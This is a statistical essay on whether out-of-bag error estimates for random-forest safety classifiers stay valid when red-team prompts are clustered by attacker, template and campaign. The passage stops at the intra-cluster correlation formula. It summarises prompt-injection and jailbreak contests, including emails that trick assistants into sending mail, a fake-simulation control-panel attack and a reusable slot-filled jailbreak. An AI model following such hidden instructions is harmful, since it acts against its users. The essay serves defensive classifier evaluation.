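# Out-of-bag error estimates for safety classifiers trained on clustered red-team data: when they are valid and when held-out evaluation is still needed

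## Safety classifiers, red-team data and the error to be estimated

A random forest is a classifier made of many decision trees, each trained on its own random sample of the training data. Each sample leaves out some examples, so a developer can classify each example using only the trees that were not trained on it. The error rate of these predictions, called the out-of-bag error, estimates the forest's error without a held-out test set. It takes almost no extra computation and is usually a good estimate when the examples are independent of one another.

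Developers train safety classifiers, which filter traffic between users and an AI system, on prompts that people write to attack such systems. These prompts are usually related, because one person writes hundreds of them or a program turns one sentence into thousands. If the classifier is a random forest, its out-of-bag error is calculated by testing each prompt only on trees that did not train on it, but those trees have often trained on a near copy. The out-of-bag error may therefore be a good estimate of the classifier's error on prompts like those in its training data, but not on new kinds of attack.

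### What a safety classifier does

A safety classifier labels a prompt or a reply as harmful or harmless, so that the operator of an AI system can block it or send it for review. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers around its language model Claude Fable 5 as "smaller, automated AI systems" that detect certain biology requests and harmful output. When one flags something, a less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers run on every request to the current Fable models and cover files and web search results as well as the user's typed text.

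A classifier's false negative rate is the share of harmful prompts it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Because the two rates have different denominators, the overall error rate can be low even when one of them is high. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, pooled 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to break its safety rules). A classifier that called every prompt in this pool harmless would have an overall error rate of only 9.2%, but a false negative rate of 100%.

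Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a score counts as harmful. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set their detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions. At that setting it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test data, a false negative rate of 6.9%. Developers have to weigh the harm from missed attacks against the harm from blocking legitimate requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier to be narrower, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests.

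### Where the harmful examples come from

To learn the difference, a classifier needs labelled examples of both kinds, and many of the harmful ones come from red-teaming. A person or a program writes a red-team prompt to make an AI system misbehave. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers to hold short conversations with AI assistants and try to get offensive or harmful replies. The researchers published the resulting 38,961 attacks and suggested, among other uses, using them to build harmfulness classifiers. About 50 of the workers wrote about 80% of the attacks.

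Programs now do much of this work. Alfano and colleagues built a system that starts from an objective and a description of the setting, and can vary the simulated user, the model under attack and the length of the session. They trained their detector on over a million labelled passages from this system and from outside vendors. In both cases there are far more prompts than separate people or ideas behind them.

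### Embeddings, trees and forests

A decision tree works on numbers, so the text of a prompt is usually converted first to an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers computed by a separate language model. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, computed embeddings for 467,057 prompts with three such models, which produced lists of 1,536, 1,024 and 384 numbers. Many embedding models learn to give similar texts similar embeddings. Near copies, such as two long prompts that differ by one noun, will therefore probably have almost the same embedding.

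The tree is a sequence of yes/no tests on those numbers. The first test might be whether the 212th number is above 0.04. The answer determines which of two tests the prompt goes to next, and this repeats until the prompt reaches an end point, called a leaf, which carries a label. During training, the algorithm picks the number and cut-off for each test that best separate harmful from harmless prompts among the training prompts that reach it. Each leaf gets the majority label of the training prompts that land in it.

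A single tree is unstable because a few different prompts in the training data can change its first test and every test below it. A random forest addresses this by growing many trees and taking the label that most of them give. Trees grown with the same data and the same choices would be identical, so the algorithm gives each tree a random sample of the training prompts and lets each test choose from only a random subset of the numbers. These random subsets make the trees more varied and the forest better, as *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) says of its own forest. The best forests that Galinkin and Sablotny found had 100 trees, each at most 20 tests deep. The prompts in a tree's sample are in-bag for that tree, and the rest are out-of-bag.

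### Which safety classifiers are forests

Few safety classifiers in commercial use are random forests, but NVIDIA ships one, NemoGuard JailbreakDetect. According to its model card, *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, the forest takes an embedding of 768 numbers and outputs a label and a confidence score. *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software, lists a forest on the same kind of embedding as the software's only model-based jailbreak detector.

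*Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes another classifier, built for a chatbot that plays the patient for medical students. Four fine-tuned language models score each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction, and a second classifier uses the scores to decide whether the message is a jailbreak attempt. Of the seven classifiers tried for this second step, a random forest had the highest accuracy on the test data. An out-of-bag error for this forest would not account for how the scoring models were trained. They learned from the same conversations as the forest, so their scores for those conversations are probably more accurate than their scores for new ones. Leaving a prompt out of a tree does not remove it from the scoring models' training data.

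Other forests are research models. Ayub and Majumdar found that a forest did best of the three methods they compared. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested a forest of 300 trees that used word and character frequencies instead of embeddings. But they write that almost all production systems rely on fine-tuned language models or on a general language model acting as a judge. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) lists Llama Guard 4, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard among the fine-tuned models.

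A linear probe is an alternative that needs less compute because it reuses work the language model has already done. While the model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations. The probe takes a weighted sum of these and turns it into a score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at Anthropic in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier.

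None of these classifiers has an out-of-bag error. A fine-tuned classifier or a probe is normally one model trained on all the training data, so no part of it was trained without a given example. A developer could create such parts by training fifty probes on fifty random samples of the data and letting them vote, which statisticians call a bagged ensemble. This takes little compute for probes, but for fine-tuned language models it means running the training fifty times, and I know of no system above that does so. Cunningham and colleagues combine two different kinds of model, but an out-of-bag estimate requires models trained on different samples.

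### Training error, test sets and clusters

A classifier's error on its training data nearly always underestimates its error on new data. A tree with no depth limit can keep splitting until every leaf holds prompts with the same label. Its training error is then zero, even if the labels are random. A forest has much the same problem, because each training prompt was used to train most of its trees.

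Developers therefore keep a test set, a portion of the prompts used only to measure the error. Ayub and Majumdar set aside 20% of their prompts at random, and so did NVIDIA. A fifth of Galinkin and Sablotny's pool is about 3,400 prompts, including some 316 of its only 1,580 jailbreaks. An estimate that needs no test set is attractive because it leaves these prompts available for training.

A test set gives a reliable estimate of a classifier's error in use if its prompts are related to the training prompts in the same way as the prompts the classifier will meet in use. The simplest case is when all prompts are independent. Two prompts are independent if knowing one wouldn't help someone who already knew the whole population of prompts to guess the other. A random test set is then enough, because its prompts are as unrelated to the training data as future prompts will be.

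Templates can make accuracy on a random test set misleading. A template is a fixed wording with slots, such as "write a bedtime story in which a friendly dragon explains how to ___". Filling the slot with "bake bread", "mend a bicycle" and "prune roses" gives three harmless prompts that share nearly every word. They form a cluster, a group of prompts that resemble one another because they share an attacker, a campaign (one organised round of red-teaming), a template or a source. Prompts in the same cluster are siblings. Suppose a red-teamer fills the same slot with a hundred dangerous tasks, and a developer puts twenty of these prompts in the test set at random. A classifier that has learned only to flag prompts that mention a friendly dragon will get all twenty right, but it will also block a parent who asks for the story about bread.

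Removing exact duplicates does not help much. Majhi and colleagues checked that no text appeared in both their training and test data, but the bread and bicycle prompts would pass that check because their wording is not identical. In the random split that *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) examined, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

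The alternative is a grouped held-out test, in which the developer sets aside whole clusters so that no test example has a sibling in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues split their data this way by conversation, with 147 conversations for training and 11 for testing.

### Three errors a developer might want

The right choice between a random test set and a grouped one depends on which error the developer wants to estimate, because "the error on new prompts" can mean at least three things.

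Same-cluster error is the error on new prompts from clusters that are already in the training data. It matters if, for example, the dragon template has leaked to a web forum, thousands of people are filling the slot with their own tasks, and we want to know what share of these prompts will get past the classifier. It is fair to estimate this error on prompts that have siblings in the training data, because the prompts the classifier sees in use will have siblings there too.

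New-cluster error is the error on prompts from clusters that are absent from training but drawn from the same population of clusters. For example, a company may be about to hire twenty more red-teamers from the same agency, with the same instructions and against the same AI system, and want to know what share of their attacks the classifier will miss. Only the people and the tricks they bring will be new. Whether a prompt comes from a new cluster depends on how the developer defines clusters. If a red-teamer whose earlier work is in the training data writes a new template, that template is a new cluster if clusters are templates, but part of an old one if clusters are people.

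Future-attack error is the error on later attacks, which may come from a changed population or respond to the classifier. An example is the share of attacks that get through six months after release, when attackers have had time to learn what triggers a block. Cunningham and colleagues assume that adversaries will develop new attacks against defences that used to work. A sample of prompts from before the release doesn't contain those attacks, however the developer divides it.

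Each of the three errors has a false negative rate and a false positive rate, since harmless prompts are clustered too. The three errors can differ widely for the same classifier. A random forest trained on fifty templates might miss 1% of new harmful prompts built from those templates, 20% of those from a new template, and half of those that arrive a year later (the figures are invented).

Researchers have begun to separate these questions in their tests. Majhi and colleagues tested their classifiers on a random mix of nine public sources, on five sources kept out of training, and on prompts disguised with altered characters. They note that the three tests "answer different generalisation questions". These tests correspond only loosely to the three errors. The first comes close to measuring same-cluster error. The second probably measures more than new-cluster error, because the five sources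 differ in their style of attack, so the population has changed along with the clusters. The third disguises prompts by fixed rules, so it only weakly approximates an attacker who watches the classifier and adapts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, likewise leaves out one whole dataset at a time, and treats attackers who adapt to the defence as a separate problem that needs its own test.

We need to know which of these errors the ordinary out-of-bag error estimates for a forest trained on red-team prompts, and how much it differs from the others. If it is close to same-cluster error, a developer who wants to estimate new-cluster error needs to either draw the trees' samples differently or use a grouped held-out test, and one who wants to estimate future-attack error needs to test on attacks that the training data could not have contained.

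## How the out-of-bag estimate works when prompts are independent

If prompts are independent, no new prompt shares a cluster with a training prompt. A developer then has one error to estimate, rather than separate same-cluster and new-cluster errors, as long as attackers do not change. Statisticians designed the out-of-bag estimate for this case. It still has biases, and a developer who finds a gap between the out-of-bag error and a test result should rule out those biases before attributing the gap to clustering.

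### The algorithm

Suppose the training data contain n prompts. For each tree, the algorithm draws n prompts at random with replacement, meaning that each prompt goes back into the pool after it is drawn. Some prompts therefore come up two or three times and others never. The algorithm grows the tree on this bootstrap sample and records the prompts that never came up, which are the tree's out-of-bag prompts.

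Each training prompt gets an out-of-bag label, which is the majority vote of the trees trained without it. The out-of-bag error is the share of training prompts whose out-of-bag label is wrong. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001), which introduced the method in its usual form, defines the error this way.

This invented example has six prompts and five trees. The first row lists the prompts each tree drew. A dash means the tree trained on that prompt, so its vote there does not count.

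| Prompt | True label | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Tree D | Tree E | Out-of-bag label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Draws* | | 2 2 3 4 6 6 | 1 1 3 5 5 6 | 2 3 3 4 5 5 | 1 2 2 2 5 6 | 2 3 3 5 6 6 | |
| 1 | harmful | harmful | – | harmless | – | harmful | harmful (right) |
| 2 | harmful | – | harmless | – | – | – | harmless (wrong) |
| 3 | harmless | – | – | – | harmless | – | harmless (right) |
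| 4 | harmless | – | harmless | – | harmful | harmless | harmless (right) |
| 5 | harmless | harmful | – | – | – | – | harmful (wrong) |
| 6 | harmless | – | – | harmless | – | – | harmless (right) |

Tree A never drew prompts 1 and 5, so its votes count only for those two. Prompt 1 gets three votes, and two are right. Prompt 2 gets one vote, from Tree B, and that vote is wrong. Two of the six out-of-bag labels are wrong, so the out-of-bag error is 2/6, or 33%.

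If its trees had no depth limit, the same forest would probably have a training error of zero. Prompt 2, for example, would get four correct votes from the trees that trained on it and one wrong vote from Tree B.

In symbols, let yᵢ be the true label of prompt i and vᵢ its out-of-bag label. Then

out-of-bag error = (1/n) × Σ 1[vᵢ ≠ yᵢ]

where the sum runs over all n prompts and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The two class-specific versions restrict the sum to one class and divide by the size of that class:

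out-of-bag false negative rate = (1/number of harmful prompts) × Σ 1[vᵢ = harmless], over the harmful prompts

out-of-bag false positive rate = (1/number of harmless prompts) × Σ 1[vᵢ = harmful], over the harmless prompts

In the table these are 1/2 and 1/4. They need no extra computation and are more useful for a safety classifier than the overall error. A developer who wants to flag a prompt when, say, 30% of the trees vote "harmful" can apply that threshold to the out-of-bag votes instead of the majority rule.

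### How many trees vote on each prompt

One draw picks a given prompt with probability 1/n and misses it with probability 1 − 1/n. The n draws are independent, so the probability that all of them miss is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This is 0.335 for six prompts and 0.366 for a hundred. Its logarithm is n × ln(1 − 1/n). For small x, ln(1 − x) is close to −x, so as n grows the logarithm approaches −1 and the probability approaches 1/e, or 36.8%. In the table, ten of the thirty tree-prompt pairs are out-of-bag, which is about what the formula predicts.

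In a forest of 100 trees, the size Galinkin and Sablotny chose, only about 37 trees therefore vote on each out-of-bag label. The estimate is the error of a forest of about 37 trees, and smaller forests tend to make more mistakes. Breiman warned that this makes the out-of-bag error too high unless the full forest is already larger than it needs to be for its error to stop falling.

The out-of-bag error usually stops falling early as trees are added. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), in the chapter *Random Forests* of *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, tracked the out-of-bag error and the test error of a spam filter as it grew to 2,500 trees, and judged that about 200 would have been enough. Trees take little compute to train, so a developer can remove the bias from having too few by growing more until the out-of-bag error stops falling. In a very small forest, some prompts may get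 no out-of-bag votes. With six prompts and five trees, the chance of this is 13% for any one prompt.

### The link to leave-one-out cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation gives almost the same error estimate as the out-of-bag method, but it is slower. The developer removes one prompt, trains a forest on the other n − 1, tests it on the removed prompt, and repeats this for every other prompt. For Galinkin and Sablotny's 17,085 prompts and 100 trees per forest, this would require growing about 1.7 million trees.

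A single large forest contains a good substitute for each of those forests. In the trees that never drew prompt 7, each draw was equally likely to be any of the other n − 1 prompts. These are the trees the algorithm would have grown without prompt 7 in the data, except that each sample has n draws instead of n − 1. With enough of them, their majority vote settles on the label that the leave-one-out forest would give. The same is true of every other prompt, so the two error rates converge as the forest grows. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman call them "almost identical" and set the proof as an exercise.

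The main attraction of the out-of-bag estimate is that it applies to a forest trained on practically all the data, because each out-of-bag label comes from what is in effect a forest trained on every prompt but one. A developer who sets aside 20% of the prompts measures a forest trained on the other 80%, which will usually be slightly worse. Leaving out only one prompt at a time is also a weakness for red-team data, because any near copies of that prompt stay in the training data.

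### Breiman's claim and its assumptions

Breiman wrote that the out-of-bag error "removes the need for a set aside test set". He based this on his 1996 study, which found the estimate to be as accurate as one from a test set the same size as the training set. For Galinkin and Sablotny's data, that would be like having another 17,085 labelled prompts for testing without having to collect them.

The claim is slightly too strong even for independent prompts. Each prompt is used to test some trees and train the rest, so the out-of-bag labels are not independent. Samyak, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for the Generalisation Error of Random Forests*, showed that confidence intervals that ignore this dependence are too narrow. But the claim is roughly right about the estimate's average value if three assumptions hold.

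The most important assumption is that the training prompts and the prompts the classifier will be used on are independent draws from one population. Samyak and colleagues start from this assumption, as does most of the theory. A weaker condition, exchangeability, is enough for the estimate to be right on average. Prompts are exchangeable if reordering them would not change the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose a company has an archive of 50,000 user prompts, labels 5,000 of them at random, and wants a forest to label the rest. The prompts may be related to each other, but any labelled prompt could just as well have been one of the unlabelled ones. A left-out labelled prompt is therefore as hard for the forest to classify, on average, as an unlabelled one. Prompts from an attacker who appears nowhere in the training data are not exchangeable with the training prompts.

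The second assumption, that use resembles training, follows from the first, but it often fails in one way that a developer can correct. Red-team data might be half harmful, while only 1% of real traffic is. If the out-of-bag false negative rate is 8% and the false positive rate is 2%, the out-of-bag error is 5%, but the error on real traffic would be 0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.1%. This correction works only if the harmful prompts in real traffic are like the harmful prompts in training, and the harmless prompts are like the harmless ones. The match is at least as doubtful for harmless prompts as for harmful ones, since ordinary users' questions may look nothing like the harmless prompts that a developer collected for training.

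The third assumption is that no data preparation step used the labels before the algorithm drew the trees' samples. If one did, a prompt's own label can affect its out-of-bag label even though none of the voting trees trained on that prompt.

### When the estimate is too high

The out-of-bag error can be much higher than the true error when the training set is small, the two classes are about equal in size, and there are many predictors (the numbers that the trees split on). An extreme example shows why. A classifier ignores the text and always gives the more common label in its training data, and the available data is ten harmful and ten harmless prompts. On new prompts, half of them harmful, it will be wrong half the time. Leave-one-out testing trains it on 19 of the 20 prompts and tests it on the one left out. If that prompt is harmful, nine harmful and ten harmless prompts remain, so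 the classifier answers "harmless". If the prompt is harmless, it answers "harmful". It is wrong every time, so the estimated error is 100%.

Trees behave like this to some extent when the predictors contain little information about the label. Suppose each tree trains on 12 of the 20 prompts, drawn without replacement. Of the trees that left out a particular harmful prompt, 43% trained on more harmless than harmful prompts, 22% trained on more harmful than harmless prompts, and the rest trained on equal numbers. The votes on that prompt therefore lean towards the wrong label. With 1,000 prompts, the first two shares are 49% and 46%, and the lean almost disappears.

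Janitza and Hornung (2018), in *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error*, measured how far the out-of-bag error exceeds the error on fresh examples. They simulated training sets of 20 to 1,000 examples with 10, 100 or 1,000 predictors, with and without a real relationship between predictors and labels. They grew 1,000 trees each time, repeated each setting 500 times, and compared the out-of-bag error with the error on 10,000 fresh examples. In the worst setting, with 20 examples, 1,000 predictors and no real relationship, the out-of-bag error was 10 to 30 percentage points too high, depending on how many predictors the algorithm considered at each split. With 1,000 examples the gap was negligible. When some predictors carried information, the gap was smaller throughout and had disappeared by 100 examples.

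The out-of-bag error was about 5 points too high on six real sets of genetic data from cancer patients, which had thousands of predictors and only 20 or 30 patients in each training sample. Ten-fold cross-validation, which leaves out a tenth of the data at a time, had much the same bias in both the simulations and the real data, so switching to it would not have reduced the bias.

Stratified subsampling did help. It draws the same fraction of each class for every tree, for example 63.2% of the harmful prompts and 63.2% of the harmless ones. Every tree then has the same mix of classes, whichever prompts it leaves out, which removes the lean towards the wrong label. In Janitza and Hornung's tests, this brought the out-of-bag error close to the test error, though it remained slightly too high on two of the six real data sets and in some simulations where many predictors carried information.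 They credit both the explanation and the remedy to Mitchell, who in 2011 studied balanced samples of fewer than 60 examples and advised treating the out-of-bag error as an upper bound.

This bias probably matters very little for most safety classifiers. Galinkin and Sablotny's pool is large, and only 9% of it is harmful. In the simulations, the bias in the overall error was already much smaller when the rarer class made up 30% of the data, and hardly visible at 17%. The numbers in an embedding are also likely to be correlated, and correlation reduced the bias in the genetic data. But if a team has just found a new kind of attack and has twenty examples of it, twenty harmless prompts and an embedding of 1,536 numbers, the out-of-bag error could be several points too high, and the team should stratify.

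A forest trained on stratified samples can still be poor at catching a rare class. In Janitza and Hornung's unbalanced simulations, the forests made many more mistakes on the smaller class than on the larger one, because trees tend to predict the label that is most common in their training data. If harmful prompts are rare and missing them is a serious error, a developer can instead draw equal numbers from each class for every tree. This normally lowers the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate, so it changes the classifier as well as the estimate.

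### When the estimate is too low

Underestimating a safety classifier's error is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a company may then release a filter that misses more attacks than expected. When prompts are independent, underestimates have two common causes.

Using the labels before sampling can make the out-of-bag error too low, even when prompts are independent. Suppose a developer adds the web domain that each prompt came from as a predictor. Some forest software needs a number in place of the name, so the developer might replace each domain with the share of its training prompts that are harmful. If a domain has only one prompt, its number is 1 when that prompt is harmful and 0 when it is harmless. Trees learn from their in-bag prompts that a high number means harm, and they then classify out-of-bag prompts using numbers computed from those prompts' own labels. A new prompt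 from an unfamiliar domain has no number based on its label.

*Out of (the) bag*, a 2024 article in *PeerJ Computer Science*, demonstrated this with pure noise. Each simulated example had one predictor with up to 200 categories and one of three labels assigned at random, so any classifier should be wrong two thirds of the time. When the software numbered the categories alphabetically, the out-of-bag error was 67%. When it numbered them using the labels, before drawing the trees' samples, the out-of-bag error fell below 67%, and it fell further with more categories and with smaller samples. The error on separate test data stayed at about 67% for all but the smallest samples. The article recommends either encoding the categories after drawing each tree's sample or using a separate test set. It also notes that the popular package ranger can do the encoding internally, so a developer may not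 realise it has happened.

Most forests that classify prompts use embeddings, which can leak the labels if the developer fine-tuned the embedding model on the same labelled prompts, but not if the model never had access to the labels. The four scoring models in the clinical chatbot that Nguyen and colleagues describe can also leak labels. Labels also leak when the developer uses the full data to pick the 500 words that best separate harmful from harmless prompts before growing the forest.

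Copying the harmful prompts to balance the classes makes the out-of-bag estimate unreliable. If the developer adds nine copies of each harmful prompt before the algorithm draws its samples, a tree that leaves out one copy will almost certainly train on another. The out-of-bag false negative rate is then a poor guide to how often the classifier will miss new attacks. Drawing equal numbers from each class for every tree balances the data without this problem.

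The other cause is choosing settings by their out-of-bag error and then reporting that error. A developer may try several embedding models, tree depths and numbers of predictors per split, and keep the combination with the lowest out-of-bag error. Some of that combination's advantage will be luck. Suppose twenty combinations all have a true error of 10% and there are 1,000 training prompts. Each out-of-bag error will typically be off by about one percentage point. If these deviations were independent, the lowest of the twenty errors would be about 8.2% on average. In practice the gap is smaller, because all twenty forests use the same prompts, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together.

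Choosing the setting with the lowest out-of-bag error tends to make that error too low as an estimate for the chosen setting. Breiman avoided this bias in the 2001 experiments on the smaller data sets by setting aside a random 10% of the data, using the out-of-bag error to choose between two settings, and reporting the error on the 10%. He did this even though the paper says that out-of-bag estimates make a test set unnecessary. Whether a developer needs a test set for this purpose depends on how many options they try. With two or three, the bias is probably too small to matter, but with sixty combinations and a threshold to pick as well, I would not report the lowest out-of-bag error as the classifier's error.

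### This forest or the average forest

The phrase "the forest's error" is still ambiguous. It can mean the error of this forest, trained on this data, over an unlimited supply of new prompts, which statisticians call the true error rate. It can also mean the expected error rate, which is the average error of all the forests that the same procedure would produce from other training sets of the same size. A company about to release a classifier cares about the true error rate, while a researcher who wants to know whether forests generally do better than linear probes cares about the expected error rate.

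The out-of-bag estimate need not track the error of a particular forest, even though it is calculated from that forest's own trees. Suppose that 10% of all attacks use role-play but, by chance, only 2% of the attacks in the training data do. The forest will probably be worse than average at catching role-play. But the out-of-bag error is calculated on the same training data, so it gives role-play little weight and may not be any higher than usual. For linear regression, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani proved that cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to different training sets better than it estimates the error of the analyst's own model. They found the same for logistic regression in simulations.

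Krupkin and Hardin (2023), in *Prediction Error Estimation in Random Forests*, found the opposite for forests. They used simulated data much like Janitza and Hornung's, with two balanced classes and 10 or 100 uncorrelated predictors, and grew 500 trees in each of 1,000 repetitions. On average, the estimates from out-of-bag error, cross-validation and separate test sets were all closer to the true error rate than to the expected one. The difference was always less than one percentage point and shrank as the training set grew. If I were a developer, I would therefore treat the out-of-bag error as an estimate of the error of the forest at hand and not worry much about the distinction.

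The same simulations give some support to Breiman's claim. Krupkin and Hardin tested a procedure that chose the number of predictors per split by the lowest out-of-bag error and then reported that same error. Despite this reuse, its estimates were closer to the true error rate than those from procedures that set aside test data, probably because setting data aside left less for training and testing. But the procedure tuned only one setting, and the simulated examples were independent. Krupkin and Hardin also leave correlated predictors and unbalanced classes to future work, and datasets of embedded red-team prompts will usually have both.

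## How red-team prompts depend on one another

Red-team prompts are not independent, because people reuse what works. A prompt may share an author with some prompts, wording with others and a goal with still others. To tell whether a left-out prompt still has related prompts in the training data, a developer needs to know which of these links exist and which are recorded.

### The attacker's habits

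Someone who writes many attacks tends to write similar ones. If a person's first five prompts all fake an error message, the sixth probably will too.

These habits matter mainly because a few people usually write most of the prompts. In the data that Ganguli and colleagues collected between November 2021 and June 2022, the roughly 50 most active workers wrote an average of about 620 attacks each, while the other 270 or so averaged about 30. The pay scheme encouraged this, because most workers received a fixed sum for every five conversations and so earned more per hour if they produced attacks faster.

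Recent collections are just as uneven. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people hid instructions in emails, files and web pages for an AI agent to read. The 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses Crucible, a website where people practise attacks on language models. The median user made 18 attempts, but one user made 37,698, or 18% of the total. About 5% of users ran scripts, which probably explains some of the largest counts.

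The table adds two more contests. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), participants were asked to trick a simulated email assistant into sending an unauthorised email. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month of attacks on AI agents in 44 simulated workplaces and services. An "attempt" is a whole conversation in the first row and a single email in the second, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

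| Source | Collected | People | Attempts | Mean per person | Concentration or repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 2021–22 | 324 | 38,961 | 120 | about 50 people wrote about 80% |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | 2024–25 | 839 | 461,640 | 550 | 208,095 distinct prompts |
| Mulla and colleagues | 2024–25 | 1,674 | 214,271 | 128 | one person made 18% |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | about 900 | |
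| Dziemian and colleagues | late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | 50 people made about 88% |

The effective number of attackers is therefore well below the headcount, which limits how precise any error estimate can be.

### The campaign's instructions and target

Everyone in a campaign is given the same task, so their prompts share wording. In three of LLMail-Inject's four levels, an attack succeeded only if the assistant sent the word "confirmation" to one particular address. Many of the attack emails therefore contain that word and that address. A classifier could catch most of them by learning the address, but that would not help it detect attacks from other sources.

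The system under attack also shapes the wording. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that direct instructions worked against Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, but worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini only when the request looked like part of the task it was already doing. In the 2022 data, 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks targeted a single model. The instructions given to workers can also leave gaps in the data. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks on their models' ability to write code, and thought that mentioning code in the instructions might have produced some.

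Many contests now run as a series of campaigns. The 2025 contest on AI agents, organised by the security company Gray Swan, introduced new goals in each of four weekly waves. Gray Swan has also repeated the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. The organisers planned new scenarios and newer models for each round, so prompts from the same round will tend to be more alike than prompts from different rounds, even if the people who wrote them don't know each other.

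### Templates

Some workers in the 2022 study filled in the template "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". Twenty groups of people for X and 26 letters for Y would give 520 attacks with almost no further thought. The researchers considered these attacks low quality and warned users of the dataset that many are redundant.

Skilled attackers use templates too. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks that differed only slightly from one another. All told the agent it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel to obey. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Prizes can encourage such reuse. The 2025 contest paid partly for the number of successful attacks, and one of its most versatile attacks was a fixed text with a slot for any harmful request.

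Researchers also build test sets by reusing attack templates. BIPIA is a collection of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, its roughly 35,000 test cases come from 50 templates. WASP, a set of 84 attacks on web-browsing agents, uses two templates.

### Repeated attempts at one goal

Attackers revise prompts that fail, so consecutive prompts are often versions of the same attack. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) released 279,000 attacks from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. Players read the model's reply and adjust their next attempt. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, teams that eventually got past a text classifier averaged 89 failed submissions before their first success at a given level. For teams that got past a language model acting as judge, the average was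 506.

Many red-team attempts are exact repeats. Of the 461,640 submissions to LLMail-Inject, 55% duplicated the text of another submission, partly because teams tried the same email against several defences.

Pfister and colleagues account for dependence between prompts by treating whole sessions, rather than single prompts, as independent draws. This is more realistic, but someone who takes part in ten sessions will probably bring the same habits to each.

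### Machine-made variations and copied datasets

Developers often create variants of the prompts they already have. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* took prompts from HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, and replaced a keyword in them with random strings of four to eight letters and digits.

Language models produce looser variations. Abdelnabi and colleagues used a language model to rewrite successful attacks for new goals, such as deleting a calendar entry instead of sending an email. The new version keeps the original attack's method but may share few of its words.

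Prompts that a developer copied from the same dataset also resemble one another. Fomin found an average textual similarity of 0.635 between prompts from the same dataset and 0.545 between prompts from different ones. The difference is large enough for a classifier to learn to recognise the source. In the same pool of 18 datasets, 10.5% of prompts had an exact copy in another dataset. All of the duplicated prompts were harmless, so the overlap affects the false positive rate and not the false negative rate.

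### How clusters nest and cross

Some clusters are nested, meaning that each falls entirely within a larger one. Each attempt belongs to one session, each session to one attacker and, if nobody joins more than one campaign, each attacker to one campaign. Nested clusters are easy to handle because a developer who holds out an attacker also holds out all of that attacker's sessions.

Clusters cross when members of one are spread over several others. In this invented example, three attackers use three templates:

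| | Dragon story | Simulation | Fake error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 prompts | – | – |
| Ben | – | 25 prompts | 10 prompts |
| Chloe | – | 30 prompts | – |

Only Ana used the dragon template, so holding out her prompts removes it from the training data. Ben and Chloe both used the simulation template. If the developer tests on Ben's prompts and trains on Ana's and Chloe's, 25 of Ben's 35 prompts still have siblings in the training data, all written by Chloe.

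Both patterns occur in real data. Dziemian and colleagues describe five groups of near-identical successful attacks. Four of the groups, including the 63 simulation attacks, each came from a single person. The fifth had 19 attacks from nine people. Each of these attacks began with harmless text, such as a job application, and then slipped in a command. The nine people may have copied a known technique or arrived at it separately, but their prompts are closely related either way.

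Attackers are also crossed with goals. The average Crucible user tried four of the 30 challenges, so holding out one challenge leaves other prompts from most of its attackers in the training data. Some prompts also belong to several clusters of the same kind. Dziemian and colleagues sorted attempts using a list of 27 strategies and found that the average attempt used four.

A developer could merge all clusters that share a prompt, which in the example would put Ben and Chloe into one cluster of 65. In a large contest, where popular techniques link most participants, this could put nearly everything into a single cluster.

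### Intra-cluster correlation

The intra-cluster correlation measures how much siblings have in common. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

intra-cluster correlation = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

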